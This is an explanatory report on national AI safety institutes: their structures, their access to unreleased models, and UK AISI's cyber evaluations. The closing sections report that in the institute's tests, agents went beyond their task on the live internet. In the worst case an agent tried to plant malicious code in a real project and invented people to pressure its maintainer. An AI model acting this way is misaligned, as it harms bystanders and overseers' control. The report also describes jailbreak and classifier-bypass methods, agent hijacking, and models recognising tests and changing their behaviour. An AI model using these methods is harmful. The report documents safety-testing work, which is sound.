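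Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 within a public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to the economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024). An overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 participating ministries and agencies, from defence to agriculture, and five research and technical organisations, including IPA. A council led by the Cabinet Office considers government policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, assesses projects. Murakami is also the group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo.

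The advantage of this form is that it reaches many sectors. For example, if Japanese hospitals start using an AI system that reads scans, two relevant bodies are already in place: the health ministry, which has a seat on the council, and the institute's healthcare working group, whose members come mainly from the private sector. The institute has similar groups on robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard).

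An arrangement with this many participants is better at agreeing on guidance than at testing a model in the two weeks before its launch, and the institute's output reflects that. It has published guides to evaluation, red-teaming, data quality and handling AI incidents, a guidebook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer, and an annual report on AI safety in Japan. The overview lists no evaluation of a named frontier model and gives no budget or staff figure.

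France's institute also coordinates other public bodies. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025, days before the Paris summit. According to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, INESIA is led by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. Its members are LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a team of experts on digital regulation. Its missions are to evaluate models, secure advanced ones and support regulation.

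France could build on existing expertise. LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations. However, most of that experience predates the current frontier models and covers systems for language, images and robots. Checking a translation program for mistakes is a different task from finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack. LNE gives no budget or staff figure for INESIA, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the institute's work is new and how much its members would have done anyway.

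### A hub with university partners

India announced its institute in January 2025 as a small central hub, with universities and other research bodies doing most of the work. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the government consulted companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, along with technology institutes and civil society groups, in October 2024. It then shifted its emphasis from regulation to setting standards and identifying risks and harm. The institute might begin with 200 million rupees, a little over $2 million, from the national AI programme's budget for safe and trusted AI.

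A hub costs little and gives a government access to specialists it could never employ full-time. In Canada, for example, CIFAR's programme funded ten small projects in June 2025 on subjects such as misinformation and making models follow human values. In November it funded two larger projects, on AI-generated material entering the justice system and on models that handle minority dialects badly.

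These questions are useful, but academics choose many of them and take years to answer them. A professor with a grant is unlikely to be free when a company offers a model for two weeks, and may lack the security clearance to test whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the grants would at first go to current and emerging risks rather than to the longer-term danger of AI much more intelligent than people. A government that relies on grants for most of its research gets a broad field of researchers, but it still has to find people elsewhere to test models.

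### A regulator with testers

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. Unlike the other institutes, it enforces a law, the AI Act, under which it supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations, and developers that don't comply with its requests can face fines.

Legal power has drawbacks, though. A developer can show an adviser an embarrassing test result and ask for help, but showing a regulator the same result may start an investigation, so companies have a reason to tell regulators little more than the law requires. A regulator must also be able to defend its tests against a company's lawyers, which favours established methods over the experimental ones often needed to test for new dangers.

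Australia is trying to separate the two jobs. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate national standards. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) called this a shift from the voluntary approach of December 2025. In September the government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. On 10 November it announced that a new regulator would enforce mandatory duties on frontier companies.

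Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards and rules

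The regulator would impose penalties and the safety institute would carry out independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported that the government was still writing the legislation, which Baker McKenzie had expected to reach parliament in early 2027. In November nobody knew which companies or models it would cover.

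This division keeps the technical staff in one place and leaves the legal disputes to others. Companies will still know that the institute's findings could lead to a fine, so they may be somewhat less open than in a voluntary relationship. The institute would also do this work on a budget that the government set when it had no plans for a regulator. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers were in the plan.

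### China's coalition

China has a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association, instead of a single state institute like Britain's. Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris summit in February 2025, and its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies already worked on AI safety, and a coalition gave foreign institutes one counterpart without Beijing having to put one of these Chinese organizations in charge of the others. But this arrangement leaves unclear who could order a test or who would have to act on a bad result.

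China's association is not a member of the Network, the group of institutes that share testing methods. The United States started the Network, whose ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China would be an awkward member because the American centre's duties include assessing Chinese models and tracking competition with China. India is not a member either, although the Network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit.

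Kenya is a member of the Network, but there is little visible sign of an institute there. Canada's briefing describes the Network as made up of "equivalent offices in ten jurisdictions", but the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* names Kenya only as a country, with no host body, budget or staff. Membership shows that a government wants to take part, but it is poor evidence that the government can test a model.

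| Body | Start | Form and host | Legal basis | Money and staff | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Coordinating office in IPA, with 12 ministries and agencies | Government decision | Not given in its 2026 overview | Guides and standards for industry |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Regulator in the European Commission | AI Act | Part of the Commission | Enforcing the AI Act |
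| Singapore | May 2024 | Centre at a university | Government designation | About A$11 million a year | Testing methods; languages |
| Canada | November 2024 | Ministry office, with research at CIFAR and the National Research Council | Government programme | C$50 million over five years; staff not given | Research grants; AI-generated content |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Unit of ETRI | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | About 30 staff planned | Research; support for Korean companies |
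| India | Announced January 2025 | Hub with university partners | Government programme | Possibly 200 million rupees at first | Standards; identifying risks |
| France (INESIA) | January 2025 | Two government offices coordinating four bodies | Government decision | Not given by LNE | Measurement; national security |
| China | February 2025 | Coalition of institutions | Unclear | Unclear | International exchange |
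| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Branch of the industry ministry | No statutory powers; law proposed | A$29.8 million over four years; staff not given | Advice to regulators; testing |
| Germany | Decided June 2026 | Under debate | Under debate | Unclear | Under debate |
| Kenya | Network member since 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Different aims under one name

The institutes have had different aims from the start. Canada has contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual model tests led by Singapore and Britain. The Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently from one language or culture to another. A model that refuses a request for a poison recipe in English may answer it in Telugu, because its developer did most of the safety training in English. A tester who speaks only English could miss this.

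Japan and South Korea focused their institutes more on domestic industry. A Japanese manufacturer that adds a language model to a robot needs to know what checks a customer will expect. It is more likely to use a guide to red-teaming than a study of whether a frontier model can copy itself. An institute with this focus could end up as a consultancy for domestic firms.

Security agencies have more influence in France, through ANSSI, and in Australia, through the Australian Signals Directorate. They know about real attacks, but they also have reasons to keep results secret.

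When Canada's institute opened, the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to examine models before release, a senior official told The Logic at the time. By July 2026 the institute was publishing advice for evaluators on what to include when reporting results, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

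### "Middle powers"

In late April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada. The aim is for these countries to do more together to shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other governments had become interested in the British institute after it tested Claude Mythos Preview that month. Kendall insisted that the plan would not weaken the relationship with Washington.

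An agreement with Australia followed on 25 May. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says that the two institutes will share information on frontier models and research findings and develop good practice in testing, and that they may exchange staff. Canada already had a C$1 million partnership with the British institute to fund alignment research, and has its own agreement with Australia. Australia's institute is small enough that borrowing one experienced tester from London for six months could matter more than a joint statement by ministers.

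Events over the summer gave these countries a stronger motive. In June, American export controls cut Australian researchers and companies off from the most advanced models. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests* used this as an argument for building national capability. In September, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. Britain said in October that its institute was testing the latest models again. But its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

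Cooperation can spread skills and save money, but it helps much less with access, because one decision in Washington could shut out every middle power at once. Together, these governments may have more bargaining power with companies that want to sell to them, but they have not yet used it.

### Are the small institutes worth having?

One argument against smaller institutes is that they duplicate work. Expensive tests for biological weapons or hacking give much the same results in Ottawa as in London, so a second team with a tenth of the money will mostly repeat the first team's work, and do it worse. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* argued that the Australian institute lacks the resources for the wide range of work expected of it. Another suspicion is that some institutes exist mainly in name, allowing a minister to announce a safety policy and send someone to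 international meetings. Australia announced its institute a week before a national plan that relied on existing laws, after it had dropped a proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI.

The suspicion is partly right. Opening an institute doesn't make anyone safer if it relabels existing work or hasn't decided what to test. Some repetition is useful because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes, but only if it can run the test properly. For the most demanding tests, a small institute would probably do better to send two people to the British institute than to set up a weaker version of the same work.

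National institutes do not duplicate each other's work, however, when they study local problems. The British institute has little reason to study how fake evidence affects Canadian courts, and it would struggle to judge whether a model's answer in Swahili is dangerous or merely odd. Local work is also the best case for a working institute in Kenya. Local tests need native speakers and people who know how the country uses AI, and they cost much less than a long trial with virologists.

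A government also needs advisers who work for it. When Australia decided to regulate frontier companies, it already had a branch that could take on the testing. Without one, it would have had to rely on results from the companies or another government, and Britain's difficulties in September showed how quickly another government's results could become unavailable. Having its own advisers is a smaller benefit than finding a dangerous flaw in a model, but a branch costing A$7.5 million a year can plausibly provide it.

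## How does an institute get access to a model and test it?

Only the developer holds the weights of an unreleased model, and neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to provide access. Every test before release therefore depends on the developer's consent. The institute has the most control in the middle of the process, when it chooses and runs the tests.

### The agreement

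UK AISI relies on what its director, Henry de Zoete, calls "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers. Most of the terms are not public, but the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* is. In it, the company agrees to work more closely with the institute and give it more technical information. In the United States, CAISI described its 2026 agreements as flexible enough to keep up with the technology, though flexible terms also make it harder to show that a company has broken them.

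The British government does not always confirm which models its institute is testing. In January 2026 a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested.

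### The version and the time available

The developer chooses which version of the model to supply. CAISI often receives models without safeguards, which are best for measuring ability, and UK AISI has tested OpenAI's Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. But to find out how well the safeguards work, an institute needs the version customers will use.

Testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy of the unreleased model saved at one point in development. The developer may keep training the model afterwards, in which case the institute has tested a slightly different model from the one the public gets.

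The launch date usually limits how long an institute has to test a model. In its account of testing Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI did not say how many days it had, but it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Long tests take up much of a short testing period. In one recent exercise, GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours per attempt, so 11 attempts in a row would have taken about 19 days. An institute can run several attempts at once, but its staff still have to work out what the model did in each.

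### Choosing the tasks

UK AISI began testing hacking skills in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It then used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute stopped relying on public challenges of this kind because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. The institute started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long series of steps.

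Another weakness of public tests is that a model may have seen the answers in training. The American centre has worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test whose questions developers cannot see. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model got roughly 67% right. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might have a harmful use.

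Some tests also need secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could evaluate models on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A company can hire virologists, but it is unlikely to know what intelligence agencies have learned about a foreign weapons programme.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the final result may not show what happened along the way. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made earlier. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

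### Drawing out what the model can do

The institute also decides how much effort to put into a test. It gives the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work, and a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when comparing models over time, but up to 100 million on its cyber ranges.

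A token limit can make a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports on six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

### Testing the safeguards

According to a *New York Times* report carried by The Indian Express in spring 2026, UK AISI's red team, led by Xander Davies, got instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that had at first refused. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. According to the report, the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

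These results show what skilled and persistent people can do. An ordinary user would probably take much longer or give up. If the red team fails, the developer learns only that this group did not find a way through in the time it had.

### The report and what the public sees

The institute gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to delay the launch. Davies said companies try to fix the problems and report back. UK AISI also shares results with British security agencies.

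Much less reaches the public. UK AISI publishes some evaluations but keeps a lot of its research private, and the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing assessments. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because nobody should publish a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. But when an institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, found something too dangerous to describe, agreed with the developer to keep quiet, or never had access.

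| Step | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Developer and institute; either can decline | Google DeepMind's published memorandum with Britain |
| Version supplied | Developer | Astra models with cyber safeguards disabled |
| Time available | Mainly the developer, through its launch date | Not stated for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Choice of tasks | Institute, with help from security agencies | Simulated company networks |
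| Tools and token budget | Institute | Up to 100 million tokens on cyber ranges |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Institute | About six hours to get past OpenAI's safeguards |
| Response to findings | Developer | Fixes reported back to UK AISI |
| Publication | Institute and its government, within any terms agreed with the developer | CAISI's assessments stopped in June 2026 |

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

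UK AISI's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

The harder test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking control of all of it. The institute estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all 10 attempts, it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

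The institute later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, that the earlier version could not complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts per model, the improvement from three successes to six could be partly luck. Two equally good models that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real.

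The evaluation does show that the model could link many steps of an attack without human guidance. Testing each skill separately could not have shown this, since a model might be good at every step and still lose track of the plan. A model from outside Anthropic, GPT-5.5, soon finished the same range in 3 of 10 attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

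The evaluation does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company, because the network had known weaknesses but no defenders or defensive tools. The institute had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The success rate is therefore hard to apply to real attacks. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the security team and make the next four much harder.

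UK AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker had already entered. Sceptics still thought the danger was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a test score. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of a rare event.

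### A better-defended network

In April the institute promised to build ranges with stronger defences, and on 1 December it described the results from one, Zero Energy. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network was more secure than The Last Ones and that its designers had not planted a route through it, so the models had to find their own.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not interrupted. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because the difference is so clear, the small number of runs matters much less than it did in April.

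Zero Energy was still easier than many real networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's reservations. Software on each computer looked for signs of attack, but no person or AI system responded to what it found. The designers switched off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. Because of a configuration error, the models started with more access than the institute intended, although they had no passwords.

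The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' ability, since a bigger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve their performance. But the success rate is not a minimum for real attacks, because a real target may have people watching. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre made the more limited claim that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help.

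### What a test before release can miss

When time is short, an institute is more likely to use tests it has already built, so it may miss a new kind of danger. Building a good test can take much longer than a developer is willing to wait. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the first models the institute tried on it succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. The institute had expected the range to stay useful for much longer, de Zoete said in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

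This problem keeps recurring because models improve so quickly. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. At the faster rate, that length about doubles while the institute builds a range that takes five months. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the institute's older set on every attempt, the longest of which would take a person 12 hours, so those tasks can no longer be used to measure how much better the next model is.

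Models that recognise a test cause the most trouble when the institute is testing how they tend to behave. If a model avoids sabotage because it suspects it is being watched, the result does not show that the model is safe. UK AISI studies whether models notice tests and change their behaviour. More realistic tests should help, but the institute cannot be sure that a test has fooled a model, and more capable models will probably be harder to fool.

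Models can also become more dangerous after the test. The second Mythos Preview checkpoint did better without a new name or launch. Even if the developer doesn't change a model, its users may connect it to better tools or let it work for longer. The institute can respond by testing again after release and showing how performance changes with the token budget. In April, it found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

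It is unclear how much institutes know about how developers build their models. The *New York Times* reported that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the best models. UK AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if a company explains its general methods but not the data or details. Without those details, testers may not know whether the developer trained the model on tasks similar to theirs, or trained it to avoid a particular kind of failure.

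### When an institute's own test went wrong

In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that, in a small number of runs of one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. The institute had given them that access because a real attacker would have it.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations but was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

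These precautions are necessary because a public body that tests models for dangerous behaviour should not expose bystanders to it. They also make the tests less realistic, since an agent that cannot look up a software manual or download a tool may fail at tasks that a real attacker's agent would complete. The pause left Britain with less capacity for its most sensitive cyber work during the weeks when its access to American models was in doubt.

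### Access granted and refused

Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let Britain's new AI safety institute test their models before release. Almost six months later, three of the four had not done so, according to a *Politico* report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The agreement had no enforcement mechanism, and the companies continued to release models.

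Access had improved by 2026. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos Preview in April. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model went on sale in September.

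Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. American testers had access to the model, but De Zoete told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States did.

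Later that month *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, also reported that a senior American official justified the request by pointing out that the companies were American.

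It is not clear whether the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed the decision to a White House request, but ITPro treated the request and the decision as separate setbacks. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation. The American official said that having the US review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model", yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

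On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain had secured access to the latest models. He gave some of the credit to a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented the announcement as an American reversal. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, and in his speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said that the government had been working to "retain" access.

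The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example did not show that their models were available again. Better evidence came in December, when OpenAI confirmed that UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they do not show whether Anthropic has fully restored access. The institute expects to test other developers' models on the range later.

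### Models that anyone can download

An institute needs no permission to test a model whose weights are public. It can take as long as it likes, repeat the tests with better tools and publish what it finds. This is how Western institutes usually test Chinese models, because they have no public agreements with the developers for early access.

However, the results come too late to prevent the release. If testers find that a downloadable model can plan a serious attack, the developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have. Testing is then mainly useful for warning the people who may have to defend themselves.

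UK AISI has used such tests to estimate how much time defenders have before open-weight models match the best closed ones in cyber ability. It found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, matched older closed models at a much lower cost. UK AISI pointed out that the comparison did not settle whether open-weight models would catch up as quickly with the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

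Haigh nevertheless expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. If he is right, an early test of a closed model is useful even to people who will never use the model, because it shows what attackers may be able to download within a year. Britain would lose much of that warning if it lost access to the closed models.

### What consent allows a company to do

A developer can withhold the model that most needs an outside test. The models that UK AISI tests before release are not a random sample, so good results for them do not show that untested models are safe.

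Relying on a company's consent can also make an institute cautious. If it publishes an embarrassing result, the company might be slower to share its next model. There is no clear evidence that UK AISI has softened its findings for this reason, and the Zero Energy report was critical. But an institute might avoid a conflict by keeping a result private, and outsiders would not know.

An advantage of voluntary access is that companies can be more open with an institute than with a regulator. Developers also have a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it, because government testers may know about threats that the company doesn't. This reason is weakest when a launch is urgent or the developer expects bad test results.

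The events of September suggest that Britain can no longer rely on a developer's consent alone, because the US government can interrupt access even when the developer is willing to provide it. A British law could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. But if a developer's own government ordered it to withhold a model, the developer would have to delay its British launch or violate either the law or the order.

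Private evaluators face a similar problem with the companies, though they may see more than the institutes do. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its four outside assessors receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the task. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can use classified knowledge and warn the operators of power stations or hospitals about what it finds, though only for models it has been able to test.

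## Has testing by the institutes made models safer?

An institute's test makes a model safer only if the developer changes something because of it, and developers rarely describe these changes publicly. The best evidence dates from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that British and American testers had found in their products.

### Flaws that developers fixed

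The clearest example of a fix involves ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had launched that July. CAISI studied the product through early access, then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

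OpenAI's own checks before launch had missed both flaws, so CAISI probably protected some users from having their accounts hijacked. But account hijacking is ordinary computer crime, far less serious than the risks the institutes were set up to study.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI was closer to that purpose. From May to August 2025 its testers tried to find universal jailbreaks that would defeat ChatGPT agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let them see prototypes of the safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The testers would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again.

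UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain its classifiers or change how it enforced its policies. One group of flaws let harmful inputs and outputs through without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have fixed these flaws, because the material bypassed it.

OpenAI does not say how many of the reports led to a fix, but it relays UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished. The testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off bans for them.

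Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers, a flaw Anthropic then patched. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address that whole class of attack, which should protect later models too. Anthropic does not report how many flaws the testers found or how often attacks succeeded before and after the repairs.

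These accounts come from the companies themselves, and NIST's statement is not independent confirmation because it cites them as evidence of CAISI's results. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so the accounts are probably reliable about what the testers found, but less so about whether the repairs were complete.

An institute's finding can also protect several generations of models, provided that the developer adds it to the tests it runs on new ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that old weaknesses had not returned.

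### From minutes to hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. Its best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer a range of requests related to biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well. By the time of the report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

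A specialist can spend seven hours looking for a jailbreak in one working day, though a novice might be banned before finding one. But if someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes to copy it. The extra time therefore helps most when the developer can spot and block new attacks quickly.

Safeguards improved unevenly. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and safeguards were often much weaker against misuse outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort and money the developer had put into them.

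This conclusion makes it hard to credit the institute with the trend. Developers had other reasons to make the effort. Anthropic needed strong classifiers for its ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI needed safeguards for products it rated High. OpenAI also says it put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Without UK AISI, the time needed to break the best models would probably still have risen, though perhaps by less.

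Two models are too few to settle whether testing has made models safer. The report does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether they came from the same company. A useful comparison would need similar models that no institute had tested, but developers that refuse testing are likely to differ in other ways, such as how much they spend on safety.

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the institute's posts with latest entries from 26 October 2026, includes no second edition of the report. But in February the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find these jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one become a poor measure of protection. In October the institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but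 that further training could potentially undo it.

### What other people learned

A test can reduce harm without changing the model if it warns people other than the developer. The Mythos Preview results in April 2026 led other governments to take an interest in UK AISI. Around the same time, the institute published work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use advanced AI. It is much harder to identify a company that secured its network because of those results.

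Evaluators learned more directly from UK AISI's accident in July. The institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reported that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone, but considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

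Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in one of 35, since both of Sol's actions came from a single run. These figures are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding its instructions, but agents sometimes exceeded them even when they had all the instructions they needed.

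The incident changed how people test models. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, lowered safeguards, monitoring and when to stop a test. It also planned to bring institutes, private evaluators and other developers together to improve shared practices. In the same post it disclosed a separate accident at the testing firm Irregular, where a configuration error had let a model attack a real website. UK AISI followed up in October with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. None of this shows that a developer made a model safer because of the incident.

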